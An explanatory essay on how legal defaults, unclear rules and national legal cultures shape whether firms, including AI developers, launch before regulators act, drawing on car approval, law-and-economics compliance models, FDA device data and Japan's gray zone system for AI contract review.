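# How National Legal Cultures and Unclear Rules Change the Risks AI Developers Take

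## What do "waiting for permission" and "proceeding until forbidden" mean?

When a new technology appears, the law often does not address whether firms may sell or use it. Firms that wait for permission treat that silence as a "no" and hold back until an authority allows the activity. Firms that proceed until forbidden treat it as a "yes" and carry on until an authority or a court stops them. The choice affects how soon the public gets a technology and how much is known about its dangers by then. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face this choice often, because much of the law that might apply to them predates their products.

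Lawmakers face a similar choice when they write rules, as car regulation shows. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, sets safety standards but does not approve cars before sale. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), a carmaker must take "reasonable care" when certifying that a vehicle complies, and a violation can cost it up to $27,168. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority must first certify that a type of vehicle meets the requirements, and member states may let only compliant vehicles onto the market.

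Tesla has gone through both systems with Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that takes over many driving tasks while the driver stays responsible. American drivers have had FSD since the end of 2020, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a European version in April 2026, after testing it for more than a year and a half. By October seven other countries had given national approvals, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). According to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, Tesla has renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving", and member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. Regulatory delay can't be measured directly from the gap of more than five years, because the European and American software differ, as RDW warns,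 and the timing of Tesla's application may explain part of the gap.

### When the check comes, and how much the rule demands

A prior approval rule bars a firm from selling or using a product until an authority approves it. Medicines are the standard example. Type approval is prior approval of a vehicle model or one of its components. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, alone issues about 50,000 type approvals a year. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority acts afterwards if the product does not meet them.

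In practice the car systems overlap more than these definitions suggest. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968. European authorities also test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations, and European makers certify for themselves that each car matches the approved type. The systems differ in that Europe requires approval before the first sale and the United States does not.

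A rule's strictness is how much it requires, regardless of who checks compliance or when. RDW describes Europe's safety and environmental requirements as stricter than America's. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, has argued the reverse in a submission to the Australian government. It calls the American system "trust-but verify" and reports that many makers find it harder to satisfy, because NHTSA can test any new car from any dealer's lot, so makers leave themselves a wide margin for error. Both parties have an interest in the comparison, but a country could clearly have lenient rules and still require approval in advance, or have strict rules without requiring it.

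Regulatory ambiguity is doubt about what the rules require or whether they apply at all. For example, US federal car safety standards come with test procedures, and a procedure may assume a part that an unusual vehicle lacks, such as a brake pedal. It was unclear whether a maker could still certify a vehicle that could not be put through the official test. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA (2020) said that it could, because the procedures bind the agency's own testing and makers need not design vehicles to fit them. The notice removed a doubt about who could lawfully certify without changing the required level of safety.

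Legal culture is the shared habits and expectations with which a country's firms, officials and courts treat law, as distinct from the text of the law. *Using The Concept of Legal Culture* (Nelken, 2004) defines it more broadly as "relatively stable patterns of legally oriented social behaviour and attitudes". Nelken warns against inferring behaviour from attitudes, because Britain and Denmark complained most about EU law but had the best records of obeying it, while Italy, where the public was most in favour of Europe, often failed to comply.

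Nelken warns that explanations based on legal culture can be circular. For example, a cautious legal culture in Japan can't explain why Japanese firms are cautious if the firms' caution is the only evidence for that culture. He also observes that legal culture can cross national borders, since lawyers in some specialisms may have more in common with colleagues abroad than with other lawyers at home. Lawrence Friedman, the American scholar who pioneered the term, distinguishes "internal" legal culture, which is the ideas and practices of legal professionals, from the "external" legal culture of the wider public. According to the Max Planck encyclopedia entry *Legal Culture*, sociologists tend to think the public's attitudes matter more, while doctrinal lawyers concentrate on the profession's. Nelken (2012) reports in *Using Legal Culture* that Friedman now calls the concept "troublesome" and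 might not use it if he were starting again.

### The protective and the permissive approach

*Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) gives a useful general account of the two legal defaults. It divides innovation into an invention, its diffusion through society, and its impact, good or bad. Regulators differ over whether anyone must establish the impact before diffusion starts.

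Under what Larouche and Yu call the protective approach, a firm needs authorisation before it can sell a new product in a regulated field. Their main example is medicines. The law first defines what counts as a medicine, and firms spend a good deal on lawyers to get the classification that suits them. A firm that sells a new medicine without authorisation risks fines, closure of its facilities or prosecution. The authority grants authorisation if the product meets set criteria, which for a medicine are safety, efficacy and quality. To show that it does, the firm pays for laboratory research, animal studies and clinical trials. After sales begin, the firm must keep monitoring the product and report what it learns.

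The permissive approach covers everything that lawmakers have not placed under the protective one. A firm may offer its invention to anyone who wants it. General law still applies, including contract, consumer protection and liability for harm, and authorities can order warnings, recalls or withdrawal once problems appear. Regulators therefore judge the product on evidence from real use, which they do not have when they decide in advance under the protective approach.

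Larouche and Yu distinguish the two approaches by the type of error each mainly tries to avoid. The protective approach guards against Type II errors, in which a harmful product reaches the public because someone underestimated its risk. In exchange, it accepts some Type I errors, in which a useful product never arrives. The permissive approach accepts that some harmful products will reach the public and be dealt with later, so that beneficial ones are not kept from people. Under either approach, the law determines who bears the burden of finding out whether a product is harmful, and whether they bear it before or after the public is exposed.

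Over time these rules turn into habits. Larouche and Yu describe how product teams in protective sectors learn to screen out risky projects early, often without thinking about the legal text. In the digital sector, the permissive habit produced the slogan "Move fast and break things". Larouche and Yu call such habits an innovation culture, which they attach to sectors rather than countries. In a footnote they guess, without offering data, that this culture varies less between countries in the same sector than between sectors in the same country. If they are right, we can predict a firm's behavior better from whether it makes aircraft or apps than from whether it is American or European.

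### Which default is better?

*Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, written by Adam Thierer (2023) for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues for the permissive default, which he calls permissionless innovation. It treats a new product as innocent until proven guilty, while the precautionary principle does the reverse. Thierer takes his evidence from the history of communications. He argues that the way American regulators allocated broadcasting licences in the 1950s kept the aspiring network DuMont from competing nationally, and viewers waited some thirty years for Fox to become the fourth national network. Computing had no such regulator, and an industry grew around the products that Steve Jobs and Bill Gates launched without asking anyone. Thierer would still rely on recalls, consumer protection law, the courts and industry standards to deal with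 harms as they appear.

An advocate chose these cases, and broadcasting differed from computing in more than its rules, since stations had to share a limited radio spectrum. The courtroom comparison is also weaker than it sounds. The presumption of innocence protects a person from punishment by the state, but nobody is punished in a drug trial, and patients suffer the harm if the authority wrongly approves the drug.

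Larouche and Yu recount a stronger argument for speed, which the economist Sam Peltzman made in 1973. He argued that American drug rules could themselves cause deaths, because sick people went without treatments that were still waiting for approval. Since both speed and delay can cause harm, a defender of precaution has to answer this argument with numbers.

The precautionary case rests on harms that arrive gradually or that nobody can undo. Larouche and Yu write of "risk creep", in which a series of small and harmless-looking steps carries a sector past the point where a relaxed attitude makes sense. Social networks are their example. By the time academics and policymakers recognised the effects on privacy, on vulnerable users and on political life, the permissive habit was too entrenched to drop easily. They also point out that the permissive approach relies on liability to keep firms careful,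 and that legislators gave online intermediaries broad immunity from liability around the turn of the century. So the digital sector, where firms rely most on permissive rules, lacked much of the usual counterweight. (The EU has since narrowed the immunity.)

Which approach is better therefore depends on how quickly a product's harms appear after release and whether a recall or software patch can repair them. Larouche and Yu doubt that either approach suits AI. Its risks look larger than those of social networks, which counts against releasing it without checks. But authorities know too little to judge AI systems before release, and the technology moves faster than approval procedures, which already struggle to keep up with medicines. Larouche and Yu instead favour "responsible innovation", in which firms, authorities and others discuss a product's likely effects while it is still in development,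 and they see the EU's AI Act as a step towards it. They concede that it works only if firms are willing to talk frankly.

### What the law says and what firms do

How formal law treats an activity it does not mention is a separate question from what firms do about it, though people often confuse the two.

Whether a developer legally needs permission depends on the field. In most fields the law allows whatever it does not prohibit, but European car law requires approval first. When a technology has no common EU rules yet, a member state may approve it as an exception under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation. Tesla's system entered the Netherlands this way, and the lack of a rule would otherwise have kept it out. In the United States, a carmaker can sell a technology that no standard covers, although it must still report and remedy safety defects.

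Firms do not always follow the legal default. They may wait where the law allows them to proceed, or proceed where it requires permission. The two defaults and two behaviors give four combinations.

| | Firms wait | Firms proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **The law allows what it does not mention** | A US carmaker shelves a vehicle because the official tests do not fit it, although it could lawfully certify the vehicle | Apple and Microsoft launch early computers and software without seeking a licence |
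| **The law requires permission first** | A drug company completes clinical trials and sells only after authorisation | Sharing-economy firms enter the regulated taxi and accommodation markets |

The shelved vehicle is hypothetical, but NHTSA's 2020 notice should prevent that kind of hesitation. Larouche and Yu call such hesitation a "chilling effect", in which a firm gives up a legally defensible activity because it fears breaking an unclear rule. They count this as a Type I error that the firm commits against itself. They mention it in connection with protective sectors, but any unclear rule can cause the same fear, and permissive systems have many unclear rules.

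In the opposite corner of the table, firms from the digital sector treat a permission requirement as an obstacle to challenge. Their habits can also spread to companies that do ask permission. Larouche and Yu see this as part of the explanation for the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019. Although aircraft need approval before they carry passengers, they argue that the software at the centre of the crashes came from an engineering culture that had grown used to fixing things later. The American aviation regulator had also delegated too much of its authority to Boeing's engineers, so part of the checking was closer to self-certification.

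The absence of a product from a country's market isn't enough to show which row of the table the country belongs in. If a statute forbids the product, only a change in the law or an exemption will help. If firms are holding back from something lawful, a short clarifying notice may be enough. A firm also doesn't always belong in the same column. Tesla released its software in the United States without approval but waited for approval in the Netherlands, which suggests that a firm's behavior depends on the consequences it expects from a violation as well as on its temperament.

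### Three outcomes to compare

Arguments about the two approaches are easier to test against observable outcomes. Deployment speed is how quickly a technology gets from working product to public use in a given country. Safety investment is the money, staff and testing time a firm devotes to preventing harm. Incident disclosure is whether, how soon and how fully a firm tells the authorities or the public about accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

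Prior approval almost by definition adds a step before deployment. Its effect on safety investment is harder to predict, because fear of lawsuits can also make a firm spend on testing, as American carmakers' margin for error suggests. Disclosure can be required with or without prior approval. European law obliges drug companies to keep monitoring approved medicines, which is justified given a long-standing estimate that adverse drug reactions kill about 197,000 people a year in the EU. American carmakers, which sell vehicles without prior approval, must also notify NHTSA when they find a safety defect.

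## Why does an unclear rule stop some firms and embolden others?

How a firm responds to an unclear rule depends partly on what it thinks a violation would cost. Economists of law call this the expected sanction, which is everything the firm would lose if an authority or court went against it, multiplied by the chance of that happening. If a violation brings a fine of $200 million and regulators pursue half of all violators, the expected sanction is $100 million. Lawsuits, legal fees and lost customers also count, and for a well-known company they can outweigh the fine.

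If the rule is clear, a firm can more or less decide what to do by comparing costs. If complying costs $50 million and breaking the rule costs $100 million, it will comply. It won't spend $51 million, because the extra million gains it nothing. If the rule is unclear, the firm doesn't know how much precaution is enough. Taking more makes it more likely to comply, but it can rarely be sure. Some firms therefore take much more precaution than they think the rule requires. Others conclude that a regulator may well punish them whatever they do, and take little.

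### Why doubt can push a firm either way

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) explains how the same legal uncertainty can stop some firms and embolden others. Many rules rest on words such as "reasonable" or "substantial", which firms have to interpret before any court does. In one of the paper's examples, sparks from a railroad's trains can set neighbouring fields on fire. The railroad can reduce the danger by running fewer trains or buying spark arresters, but it doesn't know how much precaution a court would consider reasonable.

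Uncertainty about the legal standard gives the railroad a reason to take too little care. Even if it is careless, a court might apply a lax standard and award the farmers nothing. The railroad therefore expects to pay for only some of the damage it causes, so preventing a dollar of damage saves it less than a dollar. Economists had long made the same point about criminals who often escape punishment.

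Doubt also gives the railroad a reason to take too many precautions. An extra spark arrester prevents some fires and makes a court less likely to hold the railroad liable for the rest. If the court finds no fault, the farmers bear the whole loss, so the arrester can be worth more to the railroad than the damage it prevents. According to Calfee and Craswell, earlier models of deterrence usually overlooked this, apparently because they assumed that the chance of punishment depended on the amount of law enforcement and not on how bad the offence was.

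Both incentives fit into one expression. Let x be the risk the railroad runs, L(x) the damage that others can expect from it, and F(x) the probability that a court would find that much risk illegal. L′ and F′ are the rates at which the damage and the probability rise with x. At x*, the level of risk that is best for society as a whole, the railroad's gain from running slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] · L′(x*) − F′(x*) · L(x*)

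The part before the minus sign is the extra damage that the railroad expects not to pay for. The part after it is the increase in the chance of liability, multiplied by the full amount the railroad would owe if found liable. If the result is positive, the railroad takes too little precaution, and if it is negative, too much.

How firms respond depends heavily on how uncertain the rule is. If nearly all courts would draw the line in about the same place, taking slightly more care sharply reduces the chance of liability (F′ is large), and firms tend to overcomply. If courts might draw it almost anywhere, slightly more care barely changes that chance, and firms tend to undercomply. Calfee and Craswell found overcompliance quite likely even in a plausible case where courts were as likely to be too lax as too strict.

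How courts calculate damages also matters. The expression assumes that a railroad at fault pays for all the damage. If it paid only for the damage beyond what a careful railroad would have caused, a narrow violation would cost it almost nothing, and it would have no reason to overcomply. An unclear rule therefore makes firms cautious only if the penalty rises sharply as soon as a firm breaks the rule, as with liability for the entire harm or the loss of a licence.

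### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration, but they show how easily a firm can tip from one response to the other. A firm spends an amount x on precaution, in millions of dollars. Later the authority decides how much precaution the rule required, an amount S. The firm's best guess for S is 50, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around that figure. If it has spent less than S, it pays a sanction D, which already allows for the chance that nobody pursues it. Unlike the railroad, it pays the same amount however far it fell short. The firm picks the x that minimises

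x + D · P(S > x)

where P(S > x) is the probability that the authority demands more than the firm has spent. The standard deviation of S measures how unclear the rule is: about two times in three, S falls within one standard deviation of 50.

| Standard deviation of S | Precaution if D = 100 | Precaution if D = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a clear rule) | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | about 60 | about 60 |
| 20 | 73.5 | 0 |
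| 40 | 0 | 0 |

Take the firm with D = 100. At a standard deviation of 5, spending 60 instead of 50 cuts the chance of a violation from a half to about 2%, which is a good bargain. At 20, safety costs more. The firm spends 73.5 and still has a 12% chance of falling short, so its total expected cost is about 85.5, compared with about 99 if it took no precaution. At 40 the bell curve is so flat that an extra million spent on precaution never reduces the expected sanction by a full million. The firm spends nothing and accepts an 89% chance of paying. (In the other 11% of cases the authority turns out to demand nothing at all.)

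The firm with D = 80 gives up on precautions much sooner. At a standard deviation of 20, its best level of precaution costs about 69 and brings its total expected cost to about 83. Doing nothing costs it about 79.5, so it does nothing. Firms switch at a sanction of about 84. A firm just above that figure spends about 70 and a firm just below it spends nothing, although both read the rule the same way.

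A small difference could produce the gap between 100 and 80. If both firms faced a fine of 200, one regulator could create the gap by pursuing 50% of violators while another pursued 40%. Two firms under the same regulator could differ as much because one has a brand to protect.

The drop to zero is exaggerated because every unit of precaution in the example costs the same. A real firm's first precautions are cheap and often pay for themselves by preventing accidents, so the firm would more plausibly fall back to some basic level of care, though it could still do so abruptly.

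Larger fines can correct undercompliance, but Calfee and Craswell show that the traditional formula sets them too high when the rule itself is unclear and firms pay for all the harm they cause. That formula divides the harm by the probability of punishment, so if courts punish one violator in four, each punished violator pays four times the harm. The right multiplier is smaller, and where firms already overcomply it is below one, which means courts should reduce damages.

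Courts may also impose larger fines on fewer violators. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants could steal and others decided, based on unreliable evidence, whether to punish them. Participants were less likely to punish when the fine was high and the evidence was poor. If real judges behave the same way, doubling the fine would less than double the expected sanction. Participants also stole far less often than they would have if they had cared only about their expected payoff, so the compliance model probably overstates how readily people break rules when they would gain from it.

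### Whether to launch before the rules are clear

The calculation so far concerns how careful a firm is with a product it sells. Before that, the firm has to decide whether to sell the product at all while the law is silent. Another invented example helps here. Let p be the chance that the authority later bans the product and L what the firm would lose from the ban. Let g be what it would earn by launching now instead of waiting, and m the value that would go to rivals if it waited and they did not. Waiting is the better choice if

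p · L > g + m

Suppose a firm sees a 30% chance of a ban (p = 0.3) and would lose 40 if one came (L = 40), so its expected loss is 12. Launching early would earn it 10. If no rival is about to launch (m = 0), the firm waits because the expected loss exceeds the earnings. If a rival would take customers worth 7 (m = 7), the gain from launching rises to 17 and the firm goes ahead. The rival raises the highest chance of a ban the firm will accept from 25% to 42.5%.

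Since m depends on what other firms do, both holding back and launching can be self-reinforcing. If every firm in a market holds back, none loses customers by doing so. Once one launches, the rest have a reason to follow, even though the law is no clearer. Two countries with identical rules could end up with opposite habits because one firm launched early in one country while every firm in the other held back.

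L depends a lot on how much of its investment the firm could recover after a ban. A company that can withdraw an app overnight loses less than one that has built a factory. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) point out that delay can be rational when firms can't undo an investment and don't know the future rules. They argue that doubt about the rules deters innovation more consistently than regulation itself does, especially among smaller firms. Most of the research they cite measures investment, patents and market entry, and one of the studies concerns uncertainty about monetary policy rather than unclear laws. This research supports the view that doubt makes firms invest less, but it doesn't show how careful they are with the products they do launch.

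A firm's size can make it more cautious or bolder. A large company has more to lose from a ban, because a scandal over one product can damage its other business. In *Stuck in translation*, an interview study of digital health, participants involved with drug and device companies described a "caution first" culture and attributed it to years of strict approval procedures. One project manager at a drug company blamed a "confusing regulatory landscape" and compliance staff with little experience of digital products. A start-up can't lose more than it owns, which limits L and should make it bolder. But it may also run out of money while it waits for an answer, and a large company will not.

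### Why a firm might prefer a worse but clearer rule

A less clear rule can lower a company's expected cost. In the worked example, when the standard deviation rises from 20 to 40, the expected cost for the firm with D = 80 falls from about 79.5 to about 71.5, because the authority is more likely to demand nothing.

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, the American law professors Baker and Raskolnikov find that an unclear rule's effect on a firm depends on how authorities enforce it. They concentrate on targeted enforcement, in which an authority is more likely to pursue a firm the further the firm has strayed from what the law requires. In their summary for Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, they give the example of securities regulators who are more likely to act against a company that overstated its earnings by 30% than against one that overstated them by 10%, even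 if both broke the law.

Their main example is a livestock farm under the US Clean Water Act. To avoid stricter regulation, a small farm must not be a "significant contributor of pollutants", but nobody has told it what "significant" means. The farm must decide what share of its animal waste to capture in a lagoon. In their model, the chance of enforcement equals the gap between the share the regulator thinks necessary and the share the farm captures.

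As a made-up example, suppose the farm captures 50% of its waste. If the regulator definitely requires 60%, the chance of enforcement is 10%. Now suppose the regulator is equally likely to require 40% or 80%. The average requirement is still 60%, but the chance of enforcement rises to 15%, because it is zero if the regulator is lenient and 30% if it is strict. The farm gets no reward for exceeding a lenient standard, so the chance of a lenient regulator doesn't make up for the risk of a strict one. Baker and Raskolnikov prove that this uncertainty leaves the farm worse off even if it adjusts how much it captures. The same is true if the authority pursues all violations and the fine grows with the size of the violation.

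Doubt about the chance of an inspection doesn't have this effect. If the farm thinks inspectors are equally likely to visit 20% or 40% of farms, it plans as though they visited 30%. Doubt about the size of the fine averages out in the same way. Baker and Raskolnikov conclude that a government that wants firms to be uncertain should make them uncertain about inspections and penalties, and keep the law clear. They criticise the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, for being secretive about both the law and its enforcement, since its interpretive rulings and enforcement statistics became public only after years of litigation.

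This could explain why big companies accept rules that are worse for them as long as the rules are clear. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Governments were then negotiating new limits on how multinationals shift profits between countries, and the outcome was uncertain. Three quarters of the businesses said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning.

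Survey respondents didn't have to spend any money, so the share that would really pay is probably lower. Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge that the answers could have other explanations, such as managers who dislike risk for personal reasons or a firm that is short of cash. But they show that a firm with neither problem could still want clarity enough to pay for it.

### When unclear law helps

If a firm needs permission first, uncertainty about the standard can help it. Baker and Raskolnikov consider a regulator that approves a proposal readily only if it goes well beyond what the law requires. Suppose a farm proposes to capture 70% of its waste, and its chance of approval equals the margin by which the proposal exceeds the requirement. If the regulator definitely requires 60%, the chance is 10%. If the regulator is equally likely to require 40% or 80%, the chance is 30% in the first case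 and zero in the second, which averages 15%. The argument depends on regulators being this cautious. Baker and Raskolnikov admit this is hard to prove, and they rely on intuition and private conversations with former officials.

The public may also benefit from an unclear rule. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, note that precaution costs some firms less than others. Ideally, the firms with lower costs would take more of it. Under a single clear standard, many different firms do exactly what it requires and no more. If they are unsure where the standard lies, each has a reason to weigh the cost of a little more care against a slightly lower risk of liability, and firms that can take care cheaply go further. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this the smoothing channel.

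They also describe projection, in which a firm that has to guess what "reasonable" care means judges partly by its own circumstances. A firm that finds precaution cheap will assume that others do too and that the law expects a lot, while one that finds it expensive will assume that the law expects less. These mistakes push each firm towards the level of care that suits it. The result is theoretical, and in the smoothing case it assumes that firms' beliefs about the law are right on average. That assumption may well fail, because a firm has an interest in believing that the law expects little.

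A vague rule can also hide a government's inability to enforce it. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, compare what firms learn when a government does not enforce precise and vague rules. If the rule is precise and violators go unpunished, everyone can see that the government lacks the means to enforce it. If the rule is vague, firms can't tell whether the government is unable to act or thinks nobody has broken the law, so some keep complying. That could help a new regulator with few staff, at least until firms work out which is true.

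### What people do when the law is vague

*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested the compliance model in a laboratory. Participants used a slider to choose how much of an activity to undertake, and saw the payoff at each position in numbers and on a graph. A legal standard limited the activity, and the researchers varied how unpredictable that limit was.

They found a U-shaped relationship between the unpredictability of the standard and the amount of activity. When the standard was slightly unpredictable, participants overcomplied, doing less of the activity than was best. As unpredictability increased further, they did more than was best. If we plotted precaution instead of activity, the curve would rise and then fall, like the D = 100 column in the worked example.

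People's behavior was otherwise messier than the model predicted. They overcomplied only when the standard was slightly unpredictable, and they gradually complied less often as unpredictability grew. Even the smallest amount of unpredictability made some people's choices erratic, so the standard no longer coordinated what people did. Baker and Raskolnikov object that the slider was abstract enough to represent any kind of doubt, including doubt about getting caught.

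*Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (Feldman and Teichman, 2009) compares doubt about what a law means with doubt about whether the authorities will enforce a clear law. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States each answered questions about one version of a hypothetical scenario. The versions differed in the kind of doubt but had the same expected sanction. Students were less likely to comply when the law itself was vague, although in standard economic models a rule with a 50% chance of covering an act is equivalent to a clear rule that the authorities enforce half the time.

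A plausible reason is that a vague law lets people tell themselves they are doing nothing wrong, while people who break a clear law and hope to escape punishment know they are breaking it. If companies reason like this, a vague rule will deter fewer of them than its expected sanction implies. But the participants were students saying what they would do in an imaginary case, and a company usually asks its lawyers first.

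Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance with uncertain law over time. A regulator can counter this by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still ambiguous. He also finds that firms tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain, which supports clarification as the better remedy.

Clear instructions also help people learn what to do. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants edited a document. The researchers varied whether the instructions were detailed or general, whether they referred to good faith, and whether anyone would review the work. Participants with detailed instructions did better work than those with vague ones. The researchers link this result to tasks like editing, where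 people need guidance. A firm with a new kind of product often needs guidance too, since it may be willing to take precautions but not know which ones.

### What unclear rules cost the first firm to apply

Medical devices provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices before American firms can sell them. For a new type of device, the agency may not have decided which tests it will accept, so the firm has to guess. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2014) studied approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compared the first firm to enter each new category with the second. The first firms waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval, which implies roughly 28 months for the first firm and 21 for the second. Earlier studies of drugs had found that being first was an advantage in the approval process. In the published version,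 *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs upwards of 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

Stern found that a device's technological novelty made little difference to how long the FDA took to approve it. For example, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, the agency first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1983, and from 1998 it assigned some modified models to a new product category. Those models were delayed even though the FDA had been evaluating defibrillators for years.

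Published guidance made much more difference. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* describes Stern's analysis of nine types of device for which the FDA spelled out what an application should contain and how it would be judged. Later applicants won approval about 40% faster, or 6.1 months sooner. FDAnews gives figures for individual devices, from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 for drug-eluting stents (small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine).

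Some of this improvement might have happened without the guidance, because the FDA may wait to write it until its reviewers have learned how to judge a device. Nine types of device is also a small sample. Still, the defibrillator evidence suggests that experience alone doesn't remove the delay.

These results look awkward for Baker and Raskolnikov's claim that firms seeking approval gain from unclear law, but the two concern different things. Their farm doesn't know how high the regulator will set the bar, and it may get lucky. Stern's firms didn't know what evidence to bring, and a firm can't get lucky with a missing clinical trial. Baker and Raskolnikov also count only the chance of approval and leave out the time it takes. (Whether the review makes devices safer is a further question, though Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, finds that severe adverse events did not increase when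 the United States deregulated some devices.)

The delay gives device makers a reason to let someone else go first. A device maker that waits may lose customers to rivals, as the firm in the launch example did, but it also avoids spending months helping the FDA decide how to assess the product. Firms with little money have the strongest reason to avoid that expense, and Stern's data fit this. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. FDAnews reports that small companies made up 6.9% to 17.2% of pioneers in devices, compared with 36.4% to 54.5% in pharmaceuticals.

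## In which countries do firms wait, and is legal culture the reason?

Japanese firms have the strongest reputation for waiting for permission, and American firms for proceeding until forbidden. South Korean firms may have to wait because the law often lists what they are allowed to do, an approach the government is trying to change. Chinese firms usually go ahead with the tolerance of local officials until the central government abruptly steps in. Courts, penalties and enforcement seem to explain more of these differences than national culture, which people often cite, although culture matters where enforcement is weak.

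### Japan: asking the ministry first

In *The Sandbox System Enables Rapid Development of New Technologies and Business Models*, Nakahara, the official who led the creation of Japan's regulatory sandbox, contrasts American companies that reportedly budget for fines and damages with Japanese companies that try to avoid paying them at all. Richard Dasher of Stanford University says in the same collection that Japanese companies tend to hold off developing a product until the government has decided how to regulate it. These are the impressions of two people who know Japanese business well. The only evidence Nakahara mentions, on returns on assets, concerns commercial risk in general.

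Japan's Gray Zone Elimination System gives a better view of what firms and officials do. Since January 2014, according to the Digital Agency's *Special Program for New Businesses, Grey Zone Elimination Program*, it has let firms ask whether a regulation applies to a business they are planning. *Regulatory reform system for business units*, an overview by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, explains that the firm applies to the ministry responsible for its industry, which passes the question to the ministry responsible for the regulation. The two ministries answer jointly, normally within a month, and publish a summary. The industry's ministry also helps the firm draft its application and negotiates with the other ministry on the firm's behalf.

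The system works well when the ministries can simply answer that a restriction does not apply. The bedding company Nishikawa asked whether advising customers on their sleeping environment counted as "medical practice", which only doctors may carry out. The ministries said it did not, and Nishikawa opened sleep counselling centres in more than 30 stores. Oue, in *Japan*, describes a similar question about simple blood tests done without a doctor. The number of offices offering the tests then grew enormously.

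By March 2026 METI had counted 302 answers in cases it handled, 191 of them to small and medium-sized firms, according to its *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和8年1月～3月）* (2026). The three answers it reported for early 2026 took 21 to 28 days. One concerned a product warranty that might have counted as insurance, and another concerned a program for identifying the IP addresses of cyberattackers.

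These times leave out much of the wait, because the month starts only when the ministry accepts the application. Before that, a firm can consult the ministries informally, with no such deadline. METI took on 125 of these consultations between June 2024 and March 2025. In 26 of them, more than six months had passed since METI first approached the other ministry. Only 21 led to a formal inquiry, and 18 of those got an answer. The others didn't necessarily fail, since some firms may have learned what they needed informally.

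Few firms use the system, and the number is falling. METI counted 35 answers in the year to March 2022 (*規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和4年4月～6月）*, 2022) and 15 in the year to March 2026.

### Four years of asking about AI contract review

Contract-checking software is one case where the ministries can't give a plain answer. Article 72 of Japan's Attorney Act forbids anyone but a lawyer to handle legal matters for payment. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to ¥3 million.

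On 6 May 2022 a firm asked whether it could sell a service in which AI reviews a customer's contract and points out legal risks. A month later Japan's Ministry of Justice replied that a court might find the service illegal. The ministry reasoned in *新事業活動に関する確認の求めに対する回答の内容の公表* (2022) that software can't judge whether a clause favours the customer without working out the clause's legal effect, which could count as giving a legal opinion.

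That September the online legal services company Bengo4.com (弁護士ドットコム) tried again with a much more careful application, *新事業活動に関する規制について規定する法律及び法律に基づく命令の規定に係る照会書* (2022). It described four versions of its product. The most ambitious rated the risk in each clause and suggested new wording, and the most modest only highlighted differences from the customer's own template. In case these versions were illegal, Bengo4.com offered four restrictions, such as giving the service away or selling it only to lawyers. For a start date, it wrote that it would consider launching once the interpretation of the law was clear.

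On 14 October, Japan's Ministry of Justice answered that it could not rule out a violation for any version, with or without the restrictions. It said that even a free service might count as paid if it steered customers towards the company's other products. The ministry accepted that merely highlighting different wording would hardly be legal work, and that a lawyer could use the software as an aid, but said the circumstances of a particular case could change the result.

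Asking ministries whether services were legal made matters worse for the industry. The Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform's *デジタル・ＡＩワーキング・グループ（第６回）議事録* (2026) records a January 2026 hearing with the Waseda University professor Kyoko Ishida. She explained that ministries can give only "gray" answers, because Article 72 is a criminal provision and only a court can decide whether a service breaks it. She found that a scheme meant to make companies more competitive had instead discouraged them. Yuichiro Watanabe, an in-house lawyer, said that press coverage of the ministry's doubts led to rumours that the services were illegal.

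The council discussed the problem in November 2022, and Japan's Ministry of Justice issued guidelines the following August. Under the guidelines, *ＡＩ等を用いた契約書等関連業務支援サービスの提供と弁護士法第72条との関係について* (2023), a service is lawful if the provider isn't seeking payment, the matter isn't a legal case or the work isn't legal work. Contract review software then spread, but generative AI soon raised new questions.

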